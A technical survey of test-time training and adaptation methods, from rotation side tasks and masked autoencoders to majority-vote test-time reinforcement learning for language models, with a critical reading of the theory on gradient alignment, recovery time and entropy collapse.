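Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, introduced the method with a Y-shaped network. The shared lower layers, called the encoder, turn an image into features. One branch, the main head, uses the features to name the object. The other uses them to predict whether the software rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The procedure is as follows:

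1. Before deployment, train the encoder and both heads together on labelled images, adding the two losses.
2. When a test image arrives, make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it, and rotate them.
3. Take ten small gradient steps on the rotation loss, changing the encoder.
4. Classify the original image with the adapted encoder and the unchanged main head.
5. Restore the encoder's source weights.

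That is the episodic version. The online version takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights. Both need the joint training in step 1, so neither works on a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

Much of the testing used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, a version of it with the same 15 corruptions as ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates, with corruptions at the highest severity.

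| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, average | ImageNet-C, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on object recognition only | 8.9% | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| Trained on both tasks, then fixed | 8.1% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Test-time training, episodic | 7.9% | 31.0% | 80.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2% | 20.4% | 52.4% |

The fixed model in the second row is the fair baseline, since joint training helps even without adaptation. Compared with this model, adapting to a single image lowers error on CIFAR-10-C by 2.3 points, and adapting online over a stream of images lowers it by nearly 13. The online result depends on a favorable stream, in which every image has the same corruption and the classes come in shuffled order. On ImageNet-C, the online version's accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images under most corruptions, but it gained nothing under glass blur.

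Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a domain-adaptation method that had the whole unlabelled test set in advance. The online version had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. They suggest this is because domain adaptation needs features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas the online version can forget the clean ones.

The episodic version multiplies the running time of an ordinary prediction by twice the number of copies times the number of steps, so 32 copies and ten steps would make it 640 times slower. Skipping images whose rotation loss is already low could save time. About 80% of the test images had a low loss, and the remaining 20% included most of the wrong predictions.

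### When a step on the side task helps

Let L be the loss on the main task and S the loss on the side task, with gradients g(L) and g(S) with respect to the shared weights θ. Test-time training replaces θ with θ − η·g(S). For a small step size η, the two losses become

S(θ − η·g(S)) ≈ S(θ) − η · g(S)·g(S)

L(θ − η·g(S)) ≈ L(θ) − η · g(L)·g(S).

The product in the upper line is a squared length, so the side loss always falls. The main loss falls only if g(L)·g(S) is positive, that is, if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

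For example, suppose an encoder has two weights, a main-loss gradient of (2, 1) and a step size of 0.01. If the side-loss gradient is (1, −0.5), the dot product of the two gradients is 1.5, and a step to reduce the side loss also lowers the main loss by about 0.015. If the side-loss gradient is (−1, 0.5), the dot product is −1.5, and the step raises the main loss by about 0.015. The side loss falls by about 0.0125 in both cases, so software that monitors only the side loss cannot distinguish them.

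The maximum step size depends on how sharply the main loss curves. If its curvature is at most β, any step below 2·g(L)·g(S)/(β·‖g(S)‖²) lowers the main loss. With β = 4, any step below 0.6 works in the helpful case above. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses, which have a single valley. Because neural networks do not have convex losses, Sun and colleagues also measured the correlation between the gradient product and the reduction in error on 75 corrupted test sets. It was 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the online one.

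This is strong evidence about why the method worked on those sets, but it is little help to an operator, because computing g(L) requires the correct label. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, call the explanation "intuitive but shallow". In their view, it replaces the unknown test distribution with another unknown, a side task whose gradients happen to agree with the main task's.

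Rotation fails as a side task when pictures have no obvious right way up. If the road authority mounts a camera on a gantry, looking straight down, vehicles point in every direction, and a picture contains no clue to how far the software turned it. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for ImageNet classes with this property and found five, mostly animals that people photograph from above. Adapting with the rotation task lowered accuracy on these classes.

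The self-made task can also be too easy. In a video test, many of the aeroplane frames had black bars on two sides, so the model could predict the rotation from the bars alone. Test-time training left accuracy on aeroplanes unchanged at 70.2% but raised it on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%.

Joint training does not guarantee agreement either. *MT3* (2021) trained a classifier alongside a different side task, producing similar features for two altered copies of an image. Without adaptation, this model was considerably more accurate than Sun and colleagues', but adapting it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and taking ten steps lowered it further. *MT3* addresses this with meta-learning, which includes the adaptation step in training and optimizes the model's performance after that step.

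### Filling in hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the rotation task with one that suits almost any photograph. Their network cuts an image into 196 patches, hides three-quarters of them and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. For each test image, it takes 20 gradient steps on this task, classifies the image and then resets its weights.

Training also had to change. If the encoder is first tuned for recognition alone, test-time steps on reconstruction change the features that the main head relies on. The researchers therefore froze the encoder after reconstruction training and trained only a new main head on top of it.

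On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, adaptation raised the network's average accuracy from 32.1% to 43.3%. A stronger baseline, a fixed network with an encoder tuned for recognition, reached 34.4%. Accuracy rose by six points on images with fog but by less than one on brightened images. The method also improved accuracy on images without algorithmic corruption, from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R. On a century of American yearbook portraits, where fashions and photographic quality change slowly, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

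Their explanation is statistical. A fixed model is biased towards its training data, while a model trained from scratch on one image would overfit to that image's peculiarities. Starting from the trained weights and taking a few training steps on the image gives a model between these extremes. They prove that some amount of adaptation beats none on average, in a simplified setting where the model is linear and the corruption is an unknown rotation of the data. The proof does not show how much adaptation is right for a particular image.

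The number of steps can matter a great deal. With the common optimiser AdamW, accuracy rose and then fell with more steps. Plain gradient descent was chosen instead because accuracy kept rising past 20 steps, and a single unlabelled image provides no way to find the best stopping point. In some applications, a single input does provide a way. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) studies reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. The method withholds part of each measurement from training and stops when the error on that part begins to rise. Without this check, the network overfits the measurement. The experiments also confirmed that preparation matters, since a model that had never trained on the side task gained little or nothing from adapting.

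### When the encoder learns the exercise too well

Under a large shift, learning to solve the side task can make a model worse at the main task. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) show this in *TTT++* with points in two interlocking crescents. The main task is to say which crescent a point belongs to, and the side task is to say which side of a dividing line it falls on. After a small network has learned both almost perfectly, the researchers shift and rotate all the points. Ordinary test-time training finds new features that solve the side task, but these lie in a region of feature space where the main head never trained, and the main head's boundary ends up further from where it should be.

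They also calculate what remains when the encoder has overfitted the side task completely, so that the features retain nothing about the main class except what the side label implies. If the features otherwise match those from training, accuracy is

Σ P(s) · Σ P(c|s)²,

where the outer sum runs over side labels s and the inner one over main classes c. Suppose the side task has two labels, one that goes with trucks 90% of the time and one that goes with buses 90% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the association is only 60%, accuracy is 52%, barely better than guessing. A side task therefore has to be informative about the main one.

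Their method, TTT++, makes two changes. It swaps rotation for contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. It also stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features and adds a penalty when the test features drift away from them:

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖².

In one severe case on the crescents, this raised accuracy from 50% to 93%. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's error was 29.1%, which fell to 14.3% with the rotation task, 12.6% with Tent, 10.7% with the contrastive task alone and 9.8% with the full method. The penalty mattered more on the harder shift from rendered 3D models to real photographs, where the contrastive task alone reduced the error from 58.7% to 25.7% and adding the penalty reduced it to 22.5%.

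The stored statistics are compact but come from the training data, so the developer has to ship them with the model. Matching them also assumes that the classes occur in their usual proportions, as Liu and colleagues state in their analysis. A convoy of trucks would violate this assumption, which re-estimating normalisation statistics also relies on.

### A robot that trains while it works

A robot can keep training at test time by predicting its own actions, because it has a record of what it did. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, trained a policy, the network that chooses a robot's actions, in simulation. A second head on the network predicted each action from the camera images before and after it. In the real world, the robot no longer had rewards to learn from, but it could still compare these predictions with the actions it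 had taken. It took one gradient step on the prediction error at each time step and kept the changes until the attempt ended.

The next experiment used a real robot arm that had to push a cube to a marked spot, with 25 attempts in each condition. On a patterned tablecloth, which also increased friction, the fixed policy succeeded 64% of the time and the adapting one 88%. Under moving disco lights, adaptation raised the success rate from 72% to 84%. Domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many randomly varied simulations, succeeded 64% of the time on the tablecloth and 68% under the lights. On an easier reaching task with the tablecloth, domain randomisation and adaptation both succeeded 80% of the time.

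In the same paper, Hansen and colleagues compared two side tasks in a simulated maze with new textures or lighting, and one clearly conflicted with the main task. Under new lighting, an agent trained with action prediction scored 239 when fixed and −460 when it adapted. With rotation prediction, the fixed agent scored −84 and the adapting one 312. The scores vary widely between runs, but adapting on action prediction hurt and adapting on rotation prediction helped in all four tests, which covered changes to the walls, floor, ceiling and lights. Action prediction gave the better fixed agent in three of the four tests, so a developer who chose the side task by comparing fixed agents would usually have picked the one that made adaptation harmful.

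### Lowering a language model's perplexity

For a language model, any text is a ready-made exercise, since the model can try to predict each word from those before it. Perplexity measures how badly it does. For T tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)).

If the model gives every token in a truck maintenance manual a probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20, the same as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

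Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, adapt a model by lowering its perplexity on users' questions, in the hope that its answers will improve too. Whether they do depends on the gradient condition again. A small step that makes the question x more probable changes the log probability of the correct answer y by about

η · ∇log P(x) · ∇log P(y|x).

They computed this product for 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The product was non-negative for 98.75% of the batches. This is encouraging, but averaging over 50 pairs can hide conflicts within individual pairs, and the pairs came from specialised subjects in which questions and answers share a vocabulary. A fluent question with a false premise would be just as good a training text.

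The method gives more weight to inputs with high perplexity, whereas EATA discards images with high entropy. This reversal makes sense because perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts words that somebody really wrote, so the model has more to learn from high-perplexity inputs. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's own prediction is, and training on a poor prediction does harm. Hu and colleagues found that entropy minimisation could make language models worse.

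To limit forgetting, they freeze the original weights and train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network's layers. They report at least a 20% improvement over the unadapted models on specialised subject knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on a puzzle's own examples

In 2024, test-time training became a prominent approach to ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A few examples are very little training data, so the method creates more exercises from them. It hides one example's output and trains the model to predict it from the other examples, repeating this for each example in turn. It also creates variations by rotating the grids, mirroring them and swapping colours. The method fine-tunes the model on these exercises, usually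 through a small adapter, then uses it to solve the real test grid and discards the changes before the next puzzle.

This is episodic adaptation, but the examples come with correct answers, unlike the foggy camera's images. Each puzzle also introduces a new rule, whereas fog changes only the picture.

### A majority vote as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. It usually needs someone or something to judge the outputs. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, takes the reward from a vote among the model's own answers. *TTVS* (2026), which builds on it, sets out the rule:

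1. Sample N solutions to the same question.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest.

The model then updates its weights to make rewarded solutions more likely. A vote is often more accurate than a single answer because correct solutions agree, while errors tend to be scattered across different answers. Voting doesn't require changing the model, so the trained model should be compared with the source model's voting accuracy. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can exceed this baseline and comes close to a model trained on the same test questions with the true answers. This is possible because the votes become more accurate as the model improves, which provides better labels for further training.

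A wrong label does less damage when the errors are scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten samples give four votes to 42 and one vote each to six other wrong answers. The label, 42, is wrong, but the six solutions with other answers correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right. Now suppose 42 gets five votes, 7 gets three and two other answers get one each. Eight of the ten rewards are wrong, including three that penalise the correct answer.

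Repeated training then reinforces the mistake. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, 42, with probability q = 0.6 and 7 otherwise, and that there are enough samples for 42 to win every vote. The expected reward is q, and its slope with respect to the model's logit for 42 is q(1 − q) = 0.24. One step of size 1 raises q from 0.60 to 0.66, and further steps move it towards 1. The arithmetic would be the same if 42 were correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular false answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows each round.

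Several papers try to make the vote more trustworthy. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the vote for keeping only the winning answer, so a 5–4 result produces the same label as a 9–0 one. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise learns which answers to rule out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote's reliability varies from prompt to prompt, and that the field lacks a formal account of when self-generated labels can be trusted.

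Considering the vote margin helps when votes are narrow, but it cannot detect an error that all the samples share, because a unanimous wrong answer passes any test based on agreement. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to check candidate answers before the vote determines the reward. This works only for questions that a tool can check.

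### Harder problems or shifted ones

A gain on difficult mathematics does not show that a method copes with distribution shift. A model may fail an olympiad problem that closely resembles its training data, simply because the problem is hard. Niu and colleagues distinguish two possible benefits of test-time learning, greater robustness to shift and greater capability on ordinary tasks.

Separating adaptation to a shift from general improvement requires results on both familiar and shifted inputs. Sun and colleagues found that episodic adaptation lowered error by 0.2 points on clean CIFAR-10 and by 2.3 on the corrupted version, so most of the benefit was specific to the shift. Hansen and colleagues likewise found performance virtually unchanged in the environment where the policy had trained. Hu and colleagues' tests on specialised subjects come closer to this kind of evidence than TTRL's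 majority-vote training on mathematics does. TTRL's results most naturally suggest that the model got better at hard questions of a familiar kind. That may be valuable, but it doesn't indicate what would happen if the kind of question changed.

### Models with an inner model

The methods so far add test-time training to a network that could make predictions without it. Other architectures make training part of every prediction. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) splits a single input into tokens and trains an inner model on them, one after another, with a reconstruction task. Before deployment, an outer loop adjusts this task so that the inner training produces good final predictions.

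Later TTT layers apply the same idea to long sequences of text. A layer that reads text in order needs some memory of what came before, and here the memory is the set of weights of a small inner model. Learned projections turn each token into a clue k and a target v. In the simplest case, the inner model is one number w that predicts v as w·k, and a gradient step on the squared error ½(v − w·k)² gives

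w ← w + η · (v − w·k) · k.

If w starts at 0 and η is 0.5, a token with k = 1 and v = 2 moves w to 1, and a second token with the same pair moves it to 1.5. If a later token's query is 1, the layer then returns 1.5, close to the original value of 2. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so it has to compress what it stores, whereas attention in an ordinary transformer keeps a record of every earlier token.

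End-to-end test-time training replaces the separate reconstruction task with ordinary next-token prediction. As the model processes a long document, the inner loop updates its weights to lower the next-token loss on that document. The outer loop, which runs beforehand, finds starting weights from which these updates work well. Hu and colleagues' method has a very similar inner objective but starts from a model that was not trained for such updates.

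Rehearsal addresses the weakness that *MT3* exposed in joint training. The outer loop favours inner tasks whose gradients help the main prediction, so it directly trains the two to agree, but only on the training data. Their agreement may still fail under a new shift, and good scores on long documents of a familiar kind would not reveal this.

In-context learning achieves something similar without updating any weights. A user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows the pattern in its next answer. The examples affect only the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading, so deleting the examples removes their effect. TTT layers resemble in-context learning in this respect, because their inner weights usually reset with each new sequence and their outer weights stay fixed. By contrast, the changes from test-time training with a low-rank adapter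 can outlast the prompt and affect other users' answers if nobody resets the adapter.

There is no public evidence that any widely used language model makes lasting changes to its weights from users' inputs while serving them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes fixing a model's parameters before deployment as the conventional practice. Developers can collect conversations and use them to train a later version, but Niu and colleagues classify this separately from test-time improvement because the system in use doesn't improve until the new version replaces it. Chatbots can remember a user's preferences by storing notes outside the model and adding them to later prompts, which is a form of in-context learning that carries over between conversations.

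## When can adaptation without labels be expected to work?

Lowering a proxy loss also lowers the true error only if the new inputs relate to their correct labels in the right way. This relationship can't be determined from the inputs alone, so adaptation without labels always relies on an assumption about it. Theorists have tried to work out which assumptions are enough, and how quickly a model can recover when they hold.

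### Same images, different labels

Suppose that in thick fog the roadside camera can detect only whether a large vehicle has a row of lights along its side. In a northern town, buses run with their cabin lights on and trucks are dark. In a southern town, trucks carry rows of marker lights and bus drivers switch their cabin lights off. Half the large vehicles in each town are lit, so the cameras in the two towns record identical images.

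Both cameras start with the same source model and receive the same inputs, so any adaptation method produces the same model in both towns, provided that any random choices use the same seed. The model's correct answers in the north are wrong in the south. If the source model is 70% accurate in the north, it is 30% accurate in the south, and an adaptation that raises the northern figure to 90% lowers the southern one to 10%. Every method therefore averages 50% over the two towns, as does leaving the model unchanged.

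It is reasonable to call the southern town contrived, since the training photographs presumably showed lit buses and dark trucks. But this is an assumption about labels, and no number of unlabeled foggy images can test it.

Two ordinary assumptions about a shift can also lead to opposite answers for the same input. Suppose half the vehicles in the training data were buses, and that 90% of the buses and 30% of the trucks were lit. In use, 84% of vehicles are lit. If this is a covariate shift, a lit vehicle is still a bus 75% of the time and a dark one is still a truck 87.5% of the time. The best rule is then to answer "bus" for lit vehicles and "truck" for dark ones, which is right 77% of the time. If it is a label shift, buses now make up 90% of the traffic. The same rule is then right 88% of the time, but it is no longer the best one, because even a dark vehicle is more likely to be a bus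 (56%) than a truck.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives a general version of this result. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift allow exactly one relation between the new inputs and their labels. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

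Having the training data does not remove the difficulty. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled training data as well as unlabelled new data, which is more than most test-time methods have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out what such theorems imply for three common assumptions:

- covariate shift
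- closeness of the old and new inputs, according to a distance based on how often pairs of classifiers disagree on each
- the existence of a single classifier with low error on both

Adaptation without labels requires that the training and test distributions be close and that a single classifier perform well on both. Together, these two conditions are sufficient. The covariate shift assumption, which most adaptation methods rely on, cannot replace either condition and does not guarantee success on its own.

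### How long recovery takes

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state their central assumption in terms of gradients. Sun and colleagues had shown that a small step on a side task helps when the side task's gradient agrees with the main task's. Zhou and colleagues extend this idea from one step to a whole stream and ask how long a model takes to recover after each shift.

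Let ψ be the proxy loss and ℓ the task loss, meaning the loss that someone with the correct labels would compute. At all weights within some distance of the source weights, the two gradients must satisfy

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

The alignment strength α is positive and measures how much of the task gradient is present in the proxy gradient. The bias ζ is zero or more and allows for some disagreement between the two. In the earlier two-weight example, the main-loss gradient was (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. Its dot product with the helpful side-loss gradient was 1.5, so the condition holds with α = 0.3 and no bias. Its dot product with the harmful one was −1.5, so even α = 0.1 requires a bias of at least 2.

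The excess error at each step is the task loss of the current model minus a target. The target is the task loss of whichever nearby model has the lowest proxy loss. Two definitions build on this:

- The recovery complexity τ is the number of steps after a shift until the excess error stays below ε, in the sense that at every later step the probability of exceeding ε is at most δ.
- A stream is learnable at level (ε, ρ) if some algorithm keeps the expected share of time steps with excess error above ε to at most ρ.

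These definitions capture temporary failures that average accuracy can hide. A camera that fails for an hour after every change in the weather could still have a respectable daily average.

Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound on τ for any algorithm that learns only from noisy proxy gradients:

τ ≥ constant · (C/B) · 1/(α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²),

where B is the batch size and C measures how strongly successive inputs resemble one another. With no bias, this is of order C/(Bα²ε). The proof again uses two worlds that the algorithm has to tell apart. Their best weights differ by some distance, and their average proxy gradients differ by α times that distance. If α halves, the difference is half as large but the noise is the same, so the algorithm needs four times as many batches to detect it.

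They also prove an upper bound for a very simple algorithm, which predicts on each batch and then takes one proxy-gradient step of fixed size. If the bias is small enough, it recovers within

τ ≤ constant · C/(Bα²ε) · log((Δ + ε)/ε)

steps, where Δ is the size of the shift. This result covers streams whose gradients are noisy, because batches are small or inputs are correlated. The two bounds match except for the logarithm, so under these assumptions a cleverer update rule could not do much better with the same information.

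In a simulation with a single weight, halving α roughly quadrupled the recovery time, from 19 steps at α = 0.2 to 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. Reducing the batch from 16 samples to 4 raised the time from 19 steps to 82, so the number of samples needed hardly changed. But the simulation's proxy gradient was the true gradient multiplied by α, plus a fixed bias and some noise, so these results check the algebra and not whether real networks behave this way. On real images, the effect of batch size can depend on the method. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10-C, larger batches steadily improved results for EATA and for re-estimating normalisation statistics, but not for Tent.

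The factor C matters because successive video frames often show the same vehicle. Zhou and colleagues assume that the dependence between inputs i steps apart is at most ϱ^i, which gives

C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ).

With ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 images counts as 12.8 independent images. With ϱ = 0.81, C is 37, and the same batch counts as fewer than two. C comes from an upper bound on the noise, so these are worst-case figures and a real batch may contain more information.

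For a whole stream, they approximate gradual change as a series of fixed conditions separated by K sudden shifts. If the model recovers within τ steps each time, then over T steps

ρ ≤ δ + (K + 1)τ/T.

With 10,000 steps, 20 shifts, a recovery time of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the excess error is above target at most 0.05 + 21 × 100/10,000 = 26% of the time. If α halves and the recovery time rises to 400 steps, the bound becomes 89%. With 100 shifts and the original recovery time, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

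### Alignment on real images

Zhou and colleagues then measured alignment directly. They took the dot product of the gradient of Tent's entropy loss and the gradient of the log loss with correct labels, and divided it by the squared length of the log-loss gradient. Besides CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, they used CIFAR-100-C, a similar set with 100 classes. They also reordered ImageNet-C so that successive images were correlated, with smaller values of a parameter β giving stronger correlation.

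| Stream | Average alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent | Corruptions improved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | +23.0 points | 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | +14.1 points | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 |

The ImageNet-C rows are good evidence that alignment matters. As correlation increases, alignment falls and the gain shrinks. Where alignment is negative, Tent worsens performance on every corruption.

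Comparisons between datasets give weaker support for a link between alignment and gains. Zhou and colleagues write that stronger alignment goes with larger gains, but CIFAR-10-C has the smallest positive alignment in the table and the largest gain. One possible reason is that Tent also re-estimates normalisation statistics, which can change accuracy a great deal without any gradient step. The average can also hide failures, since at β = 0.01 it is positive even though there was no improvement on three corruptions.

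The recovery bounds also do not describe how the collapse happened. In the theory, correlation makes the proxy gradient noisier but leaves it correct on average, so collecting more images helps. In the experiment, the average gradient came to point in the wrong direction. A convoy of trucks could well cause this, because normalising with the convoy's statistics removes the evidence for "truck", and Tent then makes the model more confident in whatever it predicts instead. Collecting more images would not help while the convoy lasts.

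### What the theorems leave unproved

The theorems require the proxy loss to be strongly convex near the source weights, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ, and to have its minimum in that neighbourhood. The entropy of a single two-class prediction meets neither condition. It peaks where the logit is zero, curves downwards for probabilities between about 18% and 82%, and beyond that keeps falling towards zero without reaching a minimum. The average entropy over many images could still meet both conditions as a function of the shared weights, but Zhou and colleagues assume this without demonstrating it.

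There is some evidence against a single valley, which should bring repeated runs to similar weights. The five runs of DeYO that Shamsi and colleagues compared ended 0.51 apart on average, after moving only about 0.92 from the source weights. Noise from adapting to one image at a time may account for part of that spread.

The target is the model with the lowest proxy loss, which may not be the best classifier. Suppose the source model's task loss in fog is 0.9 and the target's is 1.2. A model that adapts until its loss is 1.2 has fully recovered by this definition, although it would have done better without adapting. The alignment assumption limits this problem, because it implies that the target is worse than the best nearby model by at most ζ/(2αμ).

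The upper bound applies only if ζ/(αμ) is at most εδ/2, in which case the gap is at most εδ/4, or 0.00125 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This condition is demanding because, with α = 0.2 and μ = 1, the bias ζ must be at most 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues do not report the bias on any of the image benchmarks.

The paper claims that if the bias exceeds this limit, no algorithm can guarantee recovery, however long it runs. Its proofs do not establish this. The limit comes from analyzing one simple algorithm. The appendix bounds that algorithm's average excess error, then uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability of a large error. This argument works when the bias is small enough, but its failure at a larger bias doesn't show that recovery is impossible. The lower bound does apply to every algorithm that uses only noisy proxy gradients, but it would have to be infinite to prove recovery impossible.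 For any positive bias, it stays finite even as ε approaches zero, and it gets smaller as the bias grows.

The paper's own assumptions imply the opposite. If the proxy loss has a single valley and the gradient estimates are right on average, gradient descent with small enough steps will settle as close to the bottom as required. The bottom of the valley is the target, so the excess error can become as small as desired whatever the bias. But a biased proxy puts the target in the wrong place, as the two towns illustrate, and running for longer does not correct this.

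The bound for whole streams assumes that the model recovers within τ steps in each segment. The recovery theorem covers only conditions that stay fixed after a shift, but a real stream may keep drifting within a segment.

Zhou and colleagues prove that regret, the total excess error over the stream, is at most T(ε + Mρ), where M is the largest possible excess error. With T = 10,000, ε = 0.1, M = 2 and ρ = 0.26, the bound is 6,200. Regret therefore grows at most linearly, that is, in proportion to the stream's length. They also conclude that persistent shifts force linear regret, but the upper bound doesn't rule out slower growth. The conclusion is plausible, since the lower bound for a single shift suggests that each unpredictable shift takes up some minimum amount of time. Proving it would require a lower bound on regret over the whole stream, and the appendix has only the upper bound.

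### Why entropy minimisation helps and then harms

In this theory, a model approaches its target and stays there. But under Tent, accuracy often rises for a while and then falls. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) investigated both the rise and the fall.

The usual explanation for the rise is that confident predictions tend to be right, so the model benefits from reinforcing them. One study tested this by adapting a network to noisy ImageNet-C images and measuring its accuracy on other images with the same noise. Adapting on the full set raised accuracy by 12.4 points. The gain was still 10.5 points when the adaptation set excluded the 45% of images that the source model classified correctly, and 7.9 points when it excluded every image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely guesses. In both of these runs, the source model was wrong about every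 image it adapted to, so reinforcing correct answers cannot be the main source of the gain. Removing images according to their entropy gave similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence behind EATA's filter.

Their own explanation concerns embeddings, the feature vectors the network computes just before it classifies an image. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images, restricting the analysis to 16 broad classes. They tracked how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from each class's average embedding on clean images.

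In the first phase, the clusters become tighter and stay close to the clean averages. A blurred truck near the edge of the truck cluster moves inwards, and the classifier, which learned its boundaries on clean images, now classifies it correctly. In the second phase, the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the clean averages, so the old boundaries no longer fit them. Across test sets, tightening correlated with higher accuracy in the first phase (0.70), and drift correlated with lower accuracy in the second (−0.79). A stronger test than these correlations would be to hold the clusters in place during adaptation and see whether accuracy stayed high.

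*CAMA* (2026) proves how such a decline can end in collapse. If a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−H), where H is the batch's average entropy. This lower bound is 61% at H = 0.5 and 90% at H = 0.1. Each entropy step on the logits also widens the top class's lead, so the model tends to keep ranking that class first. This is less certain in a real network, where the step changes the logits through shared weights.

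Few batches start out so one-sided, but a milder imbalance can also raise the risk of collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that in medical imaging, collapse is more likely the further the source model's predicted class frequencies are from the true ones. Weak source models are also at greater risk, according to *ZeroSiam* (2025), because their lower accuracy makes the entropy gradients less reliable.

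The second phase can take a long time to begin, and Press and colleagues found that its onset depends on the data. A short test may miss it. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no collapse in Tent or EATA over 256 batches of changing corruptions without a reset.

An operator would like to stop adapting at the peak, but the two measurements are of little help in finding it. The clusters tighten in both phases, so their tightness doesn't show when the second phase has begun. Drift does show this, but measuring it requires clean data with known classes.

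To estimate the source model's accuracy without labels for the new data, Press and colleagues count how many of 1,000 images change predicted class during adaptation. They give more weight to changes in initially confident predictions, then convert the total into an accuracy using a curve fitted to labelled images. The estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average over 23 datasets, but by 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen to fool the model. Using this curve requires changed predictions to indicate the same accuracy on new data as on the images used to fit it, which was not the case for ImageNet-A.

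## How much accuracy does adaptation gain, and on which shifts?

The largest published gains are on images corrupted by software, which most early papers used for testing. In 2020, Wang and colleagues measured the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities. It was 49.9% with re-estimated normalisation statistics and 44.0% with Tent. Error fell to 42.3% when Tent adapted to all the images before making any predictions. The best robust-training result they cite, which combined adversarial noise with restyled images, was 47.4%.

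On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Tent reduced error from 40.8% to 14.3%. A simpler method, which only replaces the normalization statistics, reduced it to 17.3% and so achieved nearly nine-tenths of Tent's gain.

Results on other shifts were more mixed. A classifier trained on house numbers had an 18.2% error rate on handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced this to 10.0%. On a version of the digits with photographic backgrounds, new statistics left the error at 39.7%, and Tent reduced it only to 37.0%. Tent increased the error when the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

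The method's developers got these figures by testing a few networks with settings they chose. Later benchmarks run many methods in shared code, and the results depend heavily on the settings, the source model, the kind of shift and the time available.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose in advance, such as the step size or the entropy above which a filter discards an image. Developers usually choose them by trying several values on labelled data, which the roadside camera's operator does not have.

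*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that runs about ten leading methods on a range of shifts. It identifies three pitfalls in earlier work, the first of which is that hyperparameters are hard to choose. Online adaptation makes this harder because each update builds on all the earlier ones, so a step size that looks best over the first ten batches may ruin the model by the hundredth.

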